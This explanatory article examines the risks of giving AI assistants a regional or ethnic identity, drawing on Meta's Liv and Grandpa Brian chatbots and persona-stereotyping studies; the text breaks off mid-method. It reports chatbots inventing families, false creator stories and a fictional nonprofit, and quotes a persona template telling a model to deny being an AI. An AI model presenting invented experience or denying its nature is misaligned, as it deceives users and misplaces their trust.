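# Risks of giving AI assistants a regional or ethnic identity

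## What it means to give an assistant a regional or ethnic identity

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Organisations that offer them in many countries have to adapt them to the language, laws, facts and customs of each place, which is called localization. Behaviour-based localization specifies what the assistant should know and do for people in a given place. Identity-based localization presents the assistant as a member of the local group, such as a Mexican or a Yoruba woman. Many products mix the two, and the boundary between them is not always obvious.

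### How a language model gets a character

An assistant runs on a large language model, which developers first train to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. To predict an interview or a forum argument well, the model has to predict what particular people would write, so it learns to imitate many kinds of speaker. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, a stage called post-training, until it responds by default as one character, the helpful AI assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training selects and refines one of the characters the model learned in the first stage. On this view, the assistant stays rather human-like even when nobody designs it to be. Anthropic's shorter account of the theory, *The persona selection model*, gives the example of Claude promising the company's staff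 that it would deliver their snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Anthropic is less confident that the theory explains everything about its assistants, or that it will still hold as post-training grows.

An operator, the business or public body that builds a product on a model, can change the model's default character without retraining it. It does this mainly through the system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages and that users do not normally see. A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person, such as "You are a person from Mexico". Persona prompts are usually part of the system prompt, but users can also write them.

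In the notation of *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), the model draws its reply *y* from a probability distribution π_θ(*y* | *x*, *c*), where *x* is the user's question, *c* is the system prompt and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. A persona prompt changes *c* but not θ, so it adds no knowledge of Mexico beyond the words it contains. It changes how likely the model is to give each of the replies it could already produce. Many wordings of *c* can request the same persona, so an experimenter who tries only one may measure the effect of that wording rather than of the persona.

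Persona prompts differ in how fully they tell a model to adopt a human identity. The template in *Persistent Personas?* (2025) instructs the model to reflect the "experiences, beliefs, and vocabulary" of its character, to offer wisdom that only such a person would have, and never to reveal that it is an AI, even when a user asks directly. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tested system prompts for 275 roles on three open-weight models. Given a role close to ordinary assistant work, such as lawyer or debugger, the models typically took on the job while still describing themselves as AI. They more readily took on the role entirely when the researchers pushed their internal activity away from the default assistant. These results cannot settle what a model does when told that it is Yoruba, but they do show that a model can play a role without claiming to be human, so an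 operator may be able to ask for the role and prevent the claim.

Operators also shape an assistant's identity outside the model, by choosing a name, face or voice for the product. *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems*, from the Washington think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists "ethnic or cultural affinity" among the features designers can use to build an identity, along with a personal history and a worldview. It also describes a system that adopts an English accent because the user's internet address indicates a London location.

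### From local behaviour to local identity

Several choices lie between answering in Yoruba and claiming to be Yoruba. They form a ladder, here with Lagos as the example.

| Step | What the operator might specify |
|---|---|
| Local language | Reply in the language of the question: English, Yoruba, Nigerian Pidgin |
| Local facts and law | Use current naira prices and Nigerian statutes |
| Local manners | Take account of what hosts, guests and colleagues expect of one another |
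| Accent or sociolect (a way of speaking tied to a social group) | Use a Lagos accent, or the slang of young professionals |
| Name or avatar that implies a group | Call the assistant Tunde and show a young man's face |
| Identity label | "You are a Yoruba man from Lagos" |
| Membership claim | Let the assistant talk about its childhood and its cousins |

Suppose a user in Lagos asks how much to give at a colleague's wedding. Local language makes the reply readable, and it includes terms the user may take for granted, such as *aso-ebi*, the matching fabric that the couple's family sells to guests, and "spraying", which means showering the couple with banknotes while they dance. The assistant needs more than language to suggest an amount.

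Facts about local prices improve the assistant's answer. BellaNaija's *What Does It Really Cost to Be a Nigerian Wedding Guest?* puts aso-ebi fabric at ₦30,000 to well over ₦100,000, and a woman's total cost for one wedding at ₦150,000 to ₦600,000, including money for spraying. ThisDay Style, another Nigerian lifestyle publication, puts the fabric at ₦100,000 to ₦500,000. The two are probably describing different social circles, which is a reason to distrust any single "Nigerian" figure.

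Spraying banknotes is also a crime in Nigeria. Vanguard's *Detty December* (2026) reports that the country's Economic and Financial Crimes Commission warned partygoers about it again on 1 December 2026, and notes that the practice is a familiar part of the season's celebrations. allAfrica's *Nigeria: EFCC Secures Conviction of 10 for Naira Abuse* (2026) describes ten people who pleaded guilty to spraying or similar abuse of banknotes. One case involved ₦50,000 in ₦200 notes at a wedding in Delta State. The judges imposed terms of six or twelve months, with the option of a ₦100,000 fine. An assistant that recommended a bundle of small notes for the dance floor would be following custom but advising the user to break the law.

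Guests should not arrive empty-handed, according to ThisDay Style, and cash in a decorative envelope is customary. Some people treat buying the aso-ebi as the gift. Zikoko's *7 Wedding Gifts Ideas In Nigeria*, a humorous and now dated guide, excuses anyone who paid more than ₦30,000 for the fabric from giving anything else. Inflation has since made that the bottom of BellaNaija's range. Friends also pool their money, and one woman in Zikoko's *I Spent ₦4.2m on My Brother’s Wedding* found that buying the ₦40,000 fabric also committed her to contributing to the bride's present. The amount depends on how close the guest is to the couple. A best man who spoke to Zikoko gave ₦600,000 in cash to a groom he regarded as an older brother, so his gift is no guide to what a colleague should give.

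The assistant can now give a good answer without having a regional or ethnic identity. It would tell the user to find out whether the office is collecting for a joint gift, to take into account any aso-ebi already bought, to put an affordable sum in an envelope, and not to spray banknotes on the dance floor. It could also suggest a range of amounts, if it made clear that the range is rough.

Accent and sociolect are a mixed case. Replying in Pidgin to a user who writes in Pidgin is a matter of language, and the user may well want it. If the user wrote in formal English, a reply in Pidgin is based on a guess about who they are. Being a Lagosian also doesn't determine how someone speaks. *Back in Style* (2026), a paper on simulating users, draws on sociolinguistics to argue that speakers build a social type through stylistic choices, and that this type cannot be derived from demographic membership.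 A designer who gives an assistant a "Lagos voice" is therefore choosing one type of Lagosian to represent the rest.

Giving the assistant a name narrows its identity further. Tunde is a Yoruba name and Chinedu is Igbo, and Lagos is home to both groups and many others. The user should put the same thing in the envelope whichever name the assistant has.

The identity label is harder to judge, because it can change the content of the reply. "You are a Yoruba man from Lagos" may make the model more likely to mention aso-ebi and give prices in naira. But a developer can request the same things directly with "The user lives in Lagos; answer for local prices, law and customs", which also covers the law, unlike the label. The label would be worth using only if it drew out correct local knowledge that the plainer instruction missed. A fair test of this has to compare the label with both the plainer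 instruction and no instruction.

An answer gets worse when the assistant claims to belong to the group, because it can present invented experience as evidence, as in "When my cousin married in Surulere I gave ₦50,000." *From Pixels to Personas* (2024) classes a reply as self-anthropomorphic if, among other things, it pretends to a human identity or life history, such as a birthplace, family or memories. Released products have given such replies even without an ethnic persona. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio et al., 2025) collected 395 outputs from 50 published sources and sorted their human-like features into 19 types. In one output, Meta AI mentioned an almost-new air conditioner that it had "never ended up using"; in another, Google's Bard claimed to have moved on to better incense. The outputs were selected because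 people had called them human-like or harmful, so they can't be used to estimate how common such outputs are.

A simple check is to delete the assistant's statements about itself from the reply and see whether the user is less able to act. Cutting "as a Lagos boy myself" removes nothing the user needs. Cutting the cousin removes a figure that the user should never have relied on. Most of the added usefulness is therefore in place once the assistant has local manners, and a way of speaking that the user has chosen adds a little more. Defenders of identity-based design can reply that a familiar name or voice puts people at ease, and a person at ease may ask better questions. This may be a real benefit, but it concerns how users feel about the assistant and needs evidence from them.

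### The assistant, the user and the simulated respondent

Research on these questions is hard to follow because the word "persona" has several meanings. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) says the word's meaning "stays vague" and defines a persona as the characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across everything one speaker writes. This definition helps clarify what a persona is, but not whose persona a study is about.

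A regional or ethnic identity may belong to the assistant or to the user, as when the system has stored the fact that the user is Nigerian. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction, dividing the literature into role-playing, where researchers assign a persona to the model, and personalization, where the model adapts to the user's persona. In a prompt, the difference can be as small as "You are Nigerian" versus "The user is Nigerian", and an assistant can act on the second without being given the first.

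Other studies use a persona to simulate a survey respondent. The researcher describes a person by traits such as age, sex, education and country, has the model fill in a questionnaire as that person, and repeats this for a whole invented population. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that people now use these "silicon samples" to estimate opinion, do market research and test questionnaires. Much of the measured evidence on national and ethnic personas comes from such studies, and it is not very encouraging. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) compared two models with the answers of real Americans in the World Values Survey, using more than 70,000 pairs of respondent and question. Persona prompts did not clearly improve overall accuracy and in many cases made it significantly worse.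 They made little difference on most questions, and the distortions were concentrated in a small set of questions and in underrepresented subgroups.

Such a result is only indirect evidence about assistants. A simulated respondent is meant to reproduce what people think and do, including their errors, so a faithful simulation of a Lagos wedding guest may well spray the couple with cash, while an assistant ought to warn against it. A respondent also picks one option from a list, whereas an assistant writes open-ended advice and may keep talking for an hour. Survey prompts tend to combine many attributes, but a product may have only a label and a name. The respondent also has no user who might trust it as one of their own. The result is still evidence about the associations that a label calls up in a model, since the mechanism is the same. *Whose Personae?* (2025), a review of persona experiments,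 recommends that researchers define the task their personas are for and avoid overly global claims.

### The possible harms

Four harms recur in discussions of assistants with a regional or ethnic identity.

- **Stereotyping:** the assistant may present a group through its best-known clichés, which researchers can measure as caricature.
- **Worse service:** an assigned identity may make answers less accurate or less complete, even on tasks that have nothing to do with the group.
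- **False claims of lived experience:** the assistant may invent a family, a childhood or a history of discrimination, as Meta's character Liv did.
- **Misplaced trust:** users may believe advice because it seems to come from one of their own, whether or not it is correct.

Researchers had linked an assistant's implied ethnicity to stereotyping before ChatGPT was released. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger et al., 2022) identified 21 risks in six areas, including "promoting harmful stereotypes by implying gender or ethnic identity" under human-computer interaction, and classed this risk as already observed. The paper named three ways a product can imply such an identity: through the assistant's vocabulary, knowledge or vernacular; through the product description, as when users could choose between Jake (White), Darnell (Black) and Antonio (Hispanic); and through what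 the assistant tells users about itself. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a large database of AI risks, used this taxonomy as the starting point for its own.

The evidence behind the entry is mostly about gender. Its most detailed case is a study of five commercial voice assistants in South Korea, all of which had female voices and described themselves as beautiful. On ethnicity, the entry cites findings that AI systems outside the language field typically appear as White and as intelligent, professional or powerful. These findings concern the default look of AI more than assistants fitted to a minority or a region. One suggested remedy, offering many different voices, could make the problem worse if each voice stood for a group. The entry also includes vocabulary and knowledge, which complicates the ladder. A reply that is fluent in aso-ebi etiquette may lead some users to picture a Nigerian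 behind it, even if the operator never wrote an identity into the prompt.

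## What happened when companies released chatbots with an ethnic or national identity

In September 2023 Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, released 28 AI characters for users in the United States to follow and message. At least two had a Black identity: Liv, whose Instagram biography read "Proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller", and Grandpa Brian, an elderly man from Harlem.

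Meta's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023) presented the characters, "all with unique backstories", as more fun than an assistant that only answers questions. Celebrities and influencers played 14 of them. The tennis player Naomi Osaka, for example, played Tamika, an anime fan. No celebrity or influencer played Liv or Brian. According to Meta's list of the characters' accounts (2023), the company managed the profiles and their pictures, while its AI generated the replies to direct messages.

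According to 404 Media's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook*, users almost universally ignored the characters, and the remaining accounts stopped posting in April 2024, although people could still chat with them. In late December 2024, Meta executive Connor Hayes told the Financial Times that the company expected AI characters to exist on its platforms much as ordinary accounts do. People then went looking for these characters and found the old ones.

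### Liv's conversation with Karen Attiah

The columnist Karen Attiah messaged Liv and published much of the exchange in *I talked to Meta's Black AI character. Here's what she told me* (The Washington Post, 2025). Liv greeted her by asking her to "spill the tea", slang for sharing gossip. When Attiah asked questions, it said its name was Olivia Thompson and that it lived in suburban Chicago with a wife and two children. It said its mother was white, of Irish and Polish ancestry, and its father was African American, from a Georgia family.

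Attiah asked how Liv celebrated its African American heritage. Liv answered with soul food for Juneteenth, which marks the end of slavery in the United States, and for Kwanzaa, an African American festival in late December. It added that its mother's fried chicken and collard greens were famous. The answer offended partly because fried chicken has a long history in racist caricatures of Black Americans. It also fits badly with what Liv had written a moment earlier, where the mother is the white parent, so it reads more like a stock sentence about Black families than a detail about this one.

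Liv gave equally predictable answers about its white relatives, mentioning corned beef and cabbage on St. Patrick's Day and pierogies and babka at Easter. This suggests that the model produced clichés about whichever group came up. Attiah's questions also invited clichés, since most people would mention food and holidays if asked how they celebrate their heritage. The greeting is harder to excuse this way, because Attiah had not yet asked anything.

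Liv described different families to other users. It told some that it was Ethiopian Italian. The journalist Parker Molloy posted that Liv had described growing up in an Italian American home and attributed its African American English to its "wife and her squad". When Attiah asked about this, Liv called the Italian story a "false backstory" and wrote that Meta's team had given it tools for guessing users' demographics from their language. Liv claimed that it had offered Attiah's friend a "neutral" identity and Attiah the true one. Attiah, who had not told Liv that she was Black, took this to mean that the system had classed her as something other than white and adjusted its story.

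That is possible, but there is a simpler explanation. Meta's instructions may have specified a Black queer mother without describing her parents. Because a model draws each reply from a range of likely ones, Liv could then have described different families in different conversations without inferring anything about the user. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have had to ask Liv the same questions many times, using accounts with different writing styles. Nobody reported doing so before the account disappeared.

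### What the characters wrote about their creators

In the most widely repeated part of the conversation, Liv wrote that a team of ten white men, one white woman and one Asian man had created it. It called the absence of Black creators a "pretty glaring omission" and, after further questions, wrote that its existence "currently perpetuates harm".

These remarks are generated text and provide no evidence about who worked at Meta. Unless its training data or instructions include the staff list, a language model can only produce a plausible answer about who built it, and Attiah's questions made one kind of answer especially plausible. Liv's answers also clash, since they give the lead creator as Dr. Rachel Kim and refer to Kim as "her", but describe a team whose only woman was white and whose only Asian member was a man.

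Grandpa Brian also gave a false account of its origins. *Meta scrambles to delete its own AI accounts after backlash intensifies* (Morrow, 2025), a CNN article, reports a conversation in which Brian described itself as a retired African American entrepreneur, born in Harlem in 1938 to Caribbean immigrants. It said its personality was based on interviews with 100 retirees, arranged by "Seniors Share Wisdom", a New York nonprofit that does not exist. Brian first credited African American lead developers, then an Indian American lead developer and an African American consultant, whom it described as its daughter. It also dated its debut to 2020, three years before Meta launched the characters.

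Both characters became more critical of Meta as the questions became more critical. When asked about profit, Brian said Meta saw it as "a golden goose". Some of the coverage treated such lines as confessions. In the Fortune article *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them*, Ma (2025) described one account as "admitting" that its engineers did not share its race and gender. Attiah was more careful. She warned readers not to take Liv's words as fact, but noted that Meta's AI advisory team did consist entirely of white men, which readers can check independently.

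The invented biographies are still a failure of the product. When a user asked Brian where its wisdom came from, it gave a false answer about research with real elders, which would have made its advice seem better founded than it was.

### The charge of "digital blackface"

Attiah called Liv "digital blackface". In nineteenth-century American minstrel shows, white performers wore blackface, darkening their skin to play Black people as comic types. Attiah's column described digital blackface as the use of Black speech, images and stereotypes by people who are not Black, and said Black academics had warned about it for more than a decade. Their warnings were mostly about human influencers who put on Black accents and mannerisms to seem cool. Attiah applied the term to technology companies that do this to keep users engaged while Black creators remain underpaid. Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated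 profiles after uproar* (2025) reported a variant of the phrase, "digital blackface as a service". Al-Sibai's *Facebook Is Creating Fake AI-Powered Black Women While Changing Its Rules* uses the term for individuals and companies that pretend to be Black online for their own gain.

The charge of digital blackface combines a complaint about what Liv said with one about who profits. Neither depends on Liv's story of its makers. The transcript supports the complaint about what it said. In the NPR interview *Why critics say Meta's chatbot is 'digital blackface'*, Attiah compared Liv's answers to a "Hallmark card", and the host, Ayesha Rascoe, called them a caricature. As for profit, Meta owned the character, and Hayes had told the Financial Times that the aim was to make its apps more "entertaining and engaging".

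Liv's responses included a proposal for a rebuild led by Black creators, which might have fixed the problem if it were only bad writing. Attiah was not convinced. When Rascoe asked whether she would want human-like personas to be diverse, Attiah said she would prefer humans. But Meta would also have drawn fair criticism if none of its 28 characters had been Black. It could have avoided this dilemma by giving its assistants no race, but it had set out to make characters.

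Attiah argues in her column that Liv was unlike a novelist's character of another race, because characters in fiction have a consistent core, whereas Liv became whatever the model predicted would keep the user talking. A novelist also reads each line before publishing it, while nobody at Meta had approved Liv's sentence about the fried chicken. A more capable model might have described the same family consistently for years. That would answer the complaint about consistency, but a company's product would still be claiming a Black childhood.

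Attiah also told NPR that someone struggling with being Black or queer might be harmed if they grew attached to a bot like Liv and then read that the bot should not exist.

Critics have since used similar language for other kinds of AI content. Digital Humanities Now's *AI Blackface* (2026) summarises an investigation of more than 100 social media accounts, run from 34 countries, that posted sexualised AI-generated media of Black women. The accounts were not chatbots or company products, so they are not evidence about assistants.

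### The removal and Meta's explanation

Meta took down Liv's profile on Friday, 3 January 2025, while Attiah was still chatting with it. Some reports said Meta deleted all 28 characters that day. But according to Meta, as cited in Slashdot's summary of the 404 Media article, 15 were already gone, so at most 13 were left to remove.

Liz Sweeney, a Meta spokesperson, told reporters that people had confused the old accounts with the plans Hayes had described. Ammon News' *Meta is killing off its own AI-powered Instagram and Facebook profiles*, a reprint of a Guardian report, carries the full statement. Sweeney said the accounts came from a test launched in 2023 and "were managed by humans". She said Meta had found a bug that stopped people from blocking them and was "removing those accounts to fix the issue". She did not mention race, stereotypes or the invented biographies in the statement.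 Meta did not answer Morrow's follow-up questions or NPR's request for comment, and did not tell Al-Sibai whether the criticism had changed its plans for AI characters.

Meta said in 2023 that its staff ran the profiles and the AI wrote the messages, so "managed by humans" does not mean that an employee typed Liv's answers. Users had complained that they could not block the accounts, so the bug may have been one reason for the removal. The timing suggests that publicity was another, since the characters had been online for more than a year and vanished within hours of going viral. Liv's statement that Attiah's criticism led to its deletion is no more reliable than its account of Dr. Kim.

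Liv's profile carried the label "AI managed by Meta", and its photographs had a small watermark that marked them as AI-generated. Attiah knew that she was writing to a language model and still objected. According to Morrow, the backlash grew partly because the accounts described themselves as real people with racial and sexual identities. A label can prevent users from mistaking a bot for a person, but it doesn't make the bot's persona any less stereotyped. Users also couldn't tell from Brian's label that the nonprofit was fictional.

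The case shows that a large company released characters with ethnic identities, that the characters made stereotyped and false statements about themselves, and that the public reaction could be fierce. It is weak evidence of how often such failures happen, because journalists documented only two of the 28 characters, mostly by asking pointed questions about race and Meta's motives, and people shared the most startling replies. The reaction is also hard to interpret. Much of the anger was about AI accounts in general filling social media with junk, and most users had earlier responded to Liv with indifference. Neither reaction shows what Black users as a whole thought of Liv. Experiments with users, including those on African American English, are better suited to that question.

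The case also cannot show that the ethnic identity caused the failures, because Meta had given Liv a sassy personality, a family and the task of being entertaining as well. Assistants with no ethnic persona have invented personal histories too. Meta AI, for example, wrote about an air conditioner it "never ended up using". To isolate the effect of the ethnic identity, an experimenter would have to ask the same questions of Liv and of a second version with the same personality and family but no mention of race.

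### Later products in the Emirates, Estonia and Albania

At least one later plan to localize a chatbot did not involve a character. In February 2026, Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI was working on a ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates with G42, an AI conglomerate whose chairman is the Emirati president's brother. OpenAI would further train an existing model, which is far cheaper than building a new one. This version was expected to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. The ordinary ChatGPT would remain available in the country, subject to Emirati law.

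All of this is behaviour-based localization. Albergotti described no Emirati name, face or life story, so the planned product would avoid the particular failures of Liv and Brian, but it could have others. One person who worked on the project said that the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. An assistant can favour a government's views without claiming to be Emirati, and a user might find that harder to notice than an invented life story. On the same day, OpenAI promised in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that localization in its own consumer products will not change the substance or balance of facts.

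The Emirati version may not have reached users. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*, from November 2026, lists four agreements between Abu Dhabi and OpenAI and a pilot that helps officials check food imports against regulations. It does not mention a special version of ChatGPT. Until a released product can be examined, the case is evidence of what a government wants from localization, not of how well localization works.

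OpenAI's other, smaller example is a version of ChatGPT it has been piloting for students in Estonia, which incorporates the country's curricula and teaching approaches. This too localizes behaviour, since a tutor can help students with the Estonian syllabus without having an Estonian identity.

Albania went further towards a national identity. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a "minister" for public tenders, to reduce corruption. DW reported that Diella appeared in parliament as a digital figure in traditional Albanian costume and asked to be judged "not by my origin, but by my function". Diella had begun as an assistant on a government website, where it needed knowledge of Albanian procedures to help people obtain state documents. The costume added an identity through appearance, which is the same level of identity as a name or avatar.

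The main complaint about that appearance came from Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice it used. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported that she had sued the government. According to Courthouse News, Bisha had agreed to represent the website's assistant until the end of 2025 but never approved the use of her image for a minister. She told Reuters, in a report carried by GDN Online, that people who disliked the prime minister now hated her as well. The government denied any improper use and called the lawsuit "nonsense".

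We can therefore learn little about caricature from Diella. A government was presenting its own country's national dress to its own citizens, which differs from an American company writing a Black mother character for a mass audience. Opposition politicians and experts criticized the system's accountability. Bisha's case is about consent, so she would have the same grievance if the avatar wore a business suit.

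## How far personas caricature the groups they are told to belong to

Experimenters can isolate the effect of an identity label, which was not possible in Liv's conversations. They give one model many labels, ask it the same questions under each, and compare the answers with one another or with those of real people. Their results suggest that a label makes a model's answers more clichéd, but much more for some groups than for others, and hardly at all on some tasks.

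### Why a label may call up an outsider's view

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) traces the problem to how developers train models. Text seldom indicates its author's identity. When an Asian American accountant answers a tax question on a forum, nothing in the answer shows that its author is Asian. The words "an Asian person" appear mostly in writing about Asian people, which outsiders are at least as likely as members to have written. A model prompted with those words will therefore rely on that writing. This leads to misportrayal, in which the persona's answers are closer to what outsiders say when imitating the group than to what its members say.

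For example, when the researchers asked GPT-4 about immigration and told it to answer as a person with impaired vision, it said it could not fully see the images of crowds at the border. Someone with impaired vision has little reason to mention this when giving their views on immigration, but a sighted person imitating them might well do so.

The researchers also blame the training objective. A model scores better in training the more probability it gives to the words that actually come next, and they argue that this rewards the typical answer over a range of answers. The result is flattening, meaning that the persona's answers vary less than real members' views.

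This part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because the training objective does not itself favour flattening. Suppose 70% of a group's members favour a policy and 30% oppose it, and a model gives probability *q* to "favour". Its average loss, the penalty that training reduces, is −0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*). This is lowest at *q* = 0.7, so a perfectly trained model would reproduce the split. Flattening probably comes more from sparse data on small subgroups and from post-training, which favours one good answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that post-training causes it in the GPT models. But they also found flattening in a model whose makers had removed moralising answers from its training data, so efforts to make models safe cannot be the only cause.

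Their remaining concern is that the prompt itself essentialises the group, meaning that it treats the group's identity as a fixed set of characteristics that explains what its members think and do. Telling a model to speak as a Black woman assumes that being a Black woman should change the answer. This would be a problem even if the model had good information about the group.

### Comparing personas with members and with outsiders

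To test these ideas, the researchers chose 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, including combinations such as Black women, and recruited 3,200 people in the United States. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders imitated a member. In July and August 2023, they asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two small open models, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, the same questions. They told each model to speak from the perspective of, for example, an Asian person living in America, and collected 100 answers to each question.

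People and models answered in their own words. They described what it is like to have the identity in American society today, gave political opinions on subjects such as health care and gun regulation, and did annotation tasks such as judging whether a message was toxic. The researchers then deleted phrases that revealed the identity, such as "as a woman", and converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. For one measure, they found the member's answer and the outsider's answer nearest to each model answer, and checked which was closer on average. They used six such measures on four models, for 24 comparisons per question.

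On the question about identity, the White persona was significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The same was true of the non-binary persona in 16 of 24 and the persona with impaired vision in 18 of 24, but the Black and Asian personas showed no such consistent pattern. On the two political questions, the White persona was significantly closer to the outsiders in only 15 of 48 comparisons. The annotation tasks showed no misportrayal, because the labels made little difference to how people or models answered.

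Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans rarely mention their own race because they regard it as the norm, so the people who write "a White person" are often not White. The outsiders in the study fit this description, since 48 of the 100 who imitated a White person identified as Black and 28 as Asian. By contrast, other people talk a great deal about non-binary and blind people. On this explanation, a persona's accuracy depends on who usually uses the label, and minority status alone does not determine it.

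The count of 23 out of 24 overstates the evidence, because the six measures are all calculated from the same answers and so tend to give similar results. Members and outsiders also often wrote much the same things, and in those cases a persona could not be much closer to one group than to the other. Members and outsiders differed more clearly on Black identities, so a strong tendency to misportray Black people should have been fairly easy to detect. The main results don't show one, which counts against the simplest version of the theory.

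The study covers only identities in the United States. A label such as "Nigerian" might work differently, since Nigerian newspapers and forums contain a lot of writing by Nigerians about Nigerians, but a model trained mostly on American and British text would have seen less of it. These results don't show which effect would be stronger.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) supports the earlier finding that labels sometimes have very little effect. Replacing a persona's entire demographic identity shifted a model's answers to American survey questions by less than 2% of their error. The shifts did not reliably bring the answers closer to those of the group, and race had the weakest effect. A racial label may make little difference when a model only has to choose an option about public policy, but the model has much more room to express that label when it writes freely.

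### Names in place of labels

If labels distort personas because people rarely apply them to themselves in writing, names should work better, since people do sign what they write and a name is therefore more closely tied to text by people who have it. Wang and colleagues tested this with eight names, including Darnell Pierre and Imani Pierre for Black personas and Molly Cook for a White one. The names often brought the Black personas closer to what Black participants had written, but a gap remained and there were exceptions, such as Llama-2's personas of Black men. Names helped White personas less.

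However, the experiment also changed the instruction. The label prompt asked the model to speak from a group's perspective, while the name prompt told it to speak exactly like the named person. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) made a cleaner comparison by testing every combination of three ways to convey an identity and three instruction formats. The identity could be a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"), a plain label ("a Hispanic woman") or an entry in a form-like description. The format could be a direct order, a request to think of such a person, or a short interview in which the persona had already stated its details.

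Five open models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 combinations of race and gender. The researchers counted marked words, which appear significantly more often for one group than for a reference group, here White people or men. Prompting with names and the interview format produced the fewest marked words in all five models' self-descriptions, and in most models it also made the texts more varied. Hispanic, Middle Eastern and non-binary personas generally had the most marked words and the least variety.

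The marked words for Black personas included "resilience" and "strength", those for Middle Eastern men "hospitality" and "faith", and those for Asian men "martial" and "respect". The marked words for White personas, such as "yoga" for women and "beer" for men, describe looks and habits more than ancestry. Lutz and colleagues acknowledge that a marked word is not necessarily a stereotype, but they argue that self-descriptions should not differ by race or gender alone. That standard is reasonable for a short bio but would be too strict for a question about family history.

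Some models also switched languages. Although all the prompts were in English, OLMo-2-32B wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions in another language when told to think of a Hispanic person. This almost never happened when the prompt used a name instead. An assistant that a company labels Hispanic could therefore start answering English-speaking customers in Spanish.

Larger models did not do better. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B had the worst results for marked words and variety, and the much smaller OLMo-2-7B had the best. The models come from different developers, so these results do not show that size makes stereotyping worse, but they give no reason to expect that size alone will fix it.

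Names cause errors of their own. Models sometimes mistook surnames associated with Black Americans for French ones, and described a Mr. Jeanbaptiste as a history enthusiast from Paris. A name may also reduce stereotyping simply because it is a weaker signal, which the model can ignore. Even so, an operator who wants an assistant to seem local would have a reason to call it Tunde without adding that Tunde is a Yoruba man, though users could still infer a group from the name.

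### One voice for a whole group

The evidence for flattening is more consistent than the evidence for misportrayal. In the study by Wang and colleagues, all four models gave less varied answers than people did, for nearly every identity and on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. When told to answer as non-binary people, the models kept describing how hard it is when others ignore their pronouns. Real participants disagreed about pronouns, and one used both "he" and "they".

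The researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often. At 1.4, GPT-4 finally used as many unusual words and phrases as people did, but only because it had started writing nonsense. Its answers still covered a narrower range of meaning than people's answers did.

More detailed personas have not solved the problem in newer models. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, from country and social class to hobbies, and had them complete a personality questionnaire. Seven models gave answers that were more clustered than those of 2,058 real people, and adding more personas did not fill the gaps between clusters. The models that followed their assigned traits most faithfully also exaggerated them. Personas assigned high and low levels of a trait differed by more than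 six standard deviations, while psychologists usually call a difference of two "huge". Some difference was to be expected between personas assigned opposite extremes, but hardly one this large. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, found that richly detailed country personas can lose variety too, understating the differences between countries, while bare country labels overstated them.

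An assistant, like a shop worker, does not need to represent every opinion in a group. But customers who meet several workers in a shop will notice that they differ, while a company's Mexican assistant would give millions of users the same kind of Mexican. In a product, the harm of flattening a group therefore comes from repetition, and a test of one conversation will miss it.

A designer who only wants a livelier or more varied character doesn't need an ethnic label. Wang and colleagues also gave models tasks such as replying to a friend's post, and compared personas defined by race, gender or age with personas defined by personality type, star sign or random personal details. The second group produced at least as wide a range of answers. The racial personas did add greetings, with GPT-4 saying "Hey sis" as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" as a White man. Liv's invitation to "spill the tea"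 is the same kind of phrase.

### How CoMPosT measures caricature

Counting marked words shows that a persona's texts are distinctive, but people from different groups may have good reasons to write differently. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, tried to separate legitimate difference from caricature. They named their framework after the four things that define a simulation: context, model, persona and topic. They define a caricature as a simulation that sets the persona apart (individuation) and exaggerates its characteristic traits at the expense of the topic (exaggeration).

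Suppose we want to know whether GPT-4 caricatures a Hispanic person who comments on cars in an online forum. The method has four steps.

1. **Generate the defaults.** GPT-4 writes 100 comments about cars by "a person". These are the default-persona texts, and they show what ordinary talk about cars looks like. It also writes 100 comments by "a Hispanic person" with no topic given. These are the default-topic texts, and they show what the model produces when the identity is all it has to go on. Finally, it writes the 100 target texts, in which a Hispanic person comments on cars.
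2. **Test for individuation.** A classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes, learns from 80% of the target and default-persona texts to tell the two sets apart. It then has to sort the remaining 20%. An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and in that case the persona cannot be a caricature and the test stops.
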